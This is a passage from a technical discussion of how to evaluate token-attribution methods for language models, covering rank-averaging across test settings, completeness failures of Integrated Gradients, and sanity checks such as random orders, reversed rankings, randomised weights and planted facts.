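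As a remedy, Wickstrøm and colleagues rank the methods under every setting and average the ranks. On a scale where 0 is best, relevance propagation averaged 0.29 over the four datasets, KernelSHAP 0.31 and gradients 0.41. For handwritten digits, averaging reversed the default result, in which gradients had come first. But the standard deviations reached 0.31, so the averages hardly separate the methods. The procedure also needs a lot of computation, and someone still has to choose the settings. Wickstrøm and colleagues admit that a bad choice could make manipulation easier.

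They tested only one masking order. Using both would probably leave less room to pick a favorable test, since it made the rankings in Blücher and colleagues' experiment much more stable. Text generation adds more choices. With four output scores, three ways of combining scores across response tokens, four masking operations and three schedules, an experimenter can choose from 144 defensible tests. A researcher can pick a favorable one without noticing, by trying a few settings while debugging a new method and stopping when the curves look right.

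### Passing one criterion and failing another

Some attribution methods come with a guarantee that could serve as an independent check, but the guarantee can fail in practice. Integrated Gradients should satisfy completeness, meaning its attribution scores should add up to the difference between the outputs for the real input and the baseline. Nguyen found that this failed on OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. The choice of subnetworks changes abruptly as the input moves along the path from the baseline, and gradients don't capture these jumps. With 200 steps along the path, the median discrepancy was still 47% of the change in output. Keeping the choice of subnetworks fixed reduced it to 17%.

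Yet these same rankings beat random orders on 91% of target tokens under deletion and 78% under insertion. The size of the completeness error correlated only weakly with how well a ranking did (−0.26 and −0.22). Nguyen concludes that if we had relied on completeness, we would have rejected rankings that the masking test shows to be correct.

The word "correct" is too strong, because the test masked 12 positions and used five random orders, and an order doesn't have to be very good to beat a random one. In the four-token example, the order A, C, B, D gets half the attainable area and still beats the random average of zero. But Nguyen's main point holds, because the masking test depends on the order of the scores rather than their total, which is what completeness concerns.

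An attribution can also satisfy completeness and still rank the tokens badly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that a method with completeness built in passes a completeness test trivially. If the filler tokens C and D get scores of 0.5 and 0.3, and A and B get zero, the scores add up to 0.8, exactly the drop from the full prompt to the masked one, but the ABPC is −0.32, the worst possible.

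### Checks that catch these faults

Every test should include random orders. *Compared to What?* (2026) explains why in a related setting, where researchers change one detail of a prompt, such as a person's gender, and treat any change in the output as its effect. Models may react to almost any rewording, so the effect has to exceed that of a harmless edit. Masking tests should also include a stricter random order that shuffles tokens only within their word class, because a method that ranks every noun above every "the" will beat a fully random order without using any information about the model. Shuffling the top-ranked tokens among themselves, as Wang and Wang did with pixels, shows whether the area depends on their exact order or on the gaps they leave when masked.

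Reversing the ranking tests the software. When the output score involves no random sampling, the ABPC should change sign and keep exactly the same magnitude. If it doesn't, the two runs probably use different replacements, break ties differently, or adjust the curves after computing them.

To run the randomised-weights check, the experimenter replaces the model's trained weights with random numbers, recomputes the attributions and compares the two rankings. If the rankings are very similar, the attributions reflect the prompt rather than the model. Ra-NEM passed, with a correlation of 0.051, but this is limited evidence of faithfulness. Ra-NEM uses the classifier's internal activity, and scrambling that activity would probably change Ra-NEM's output even if it had only learned to outline objects. The check also doesn't test the area itself. Crothers and colleagues cite earlier work in which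 untrained classifiers scored well above random masking. This can happen because an attribution can be faithful to a model that has learned nothing.

In an ordinary prompt, the experimenter doesn't know which parts caused the answer, so it helps to plant a cause. Zhou and Shah did this by retraining their classifier on altered data. That is rarely practical for a large language model, but the experimenter can plant an invented fact in the prompt instead. The experimenter adds "The code for the blue locker is 7413" to a long document, asks for the code, and confirms that the model can't answer without the sentence. A faithful ranking should put that sentence at or near the top. Repeating the fact elsewhere in the document tests how the method handles redundancy. The model should still give the code when either copy is masked but not when both are, and the experimenter can check where the method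 ranks the two copies. In ordinary prompts, the experimenter can look for such pairs by masking sentences two at a time, which takes 190 runs for 20 sentences. Masking every pair of tokens in a 1,000-token prompt would take 499,500 runs.

The last check is to write down these settings before running the comparison: the output score, the way of combining scores across the response, the masking operations, the schedule, the competing methods and the rule for excluding prompts. Any tuning should use separate prompts. If a method has trained on one kind of masking, or searched for the order that does best under it, the deciding test should use another kind, and preferably a planted cause as well. If several settings seem equally reasonable, the experimenter can run them all and publish each method's rank under each.
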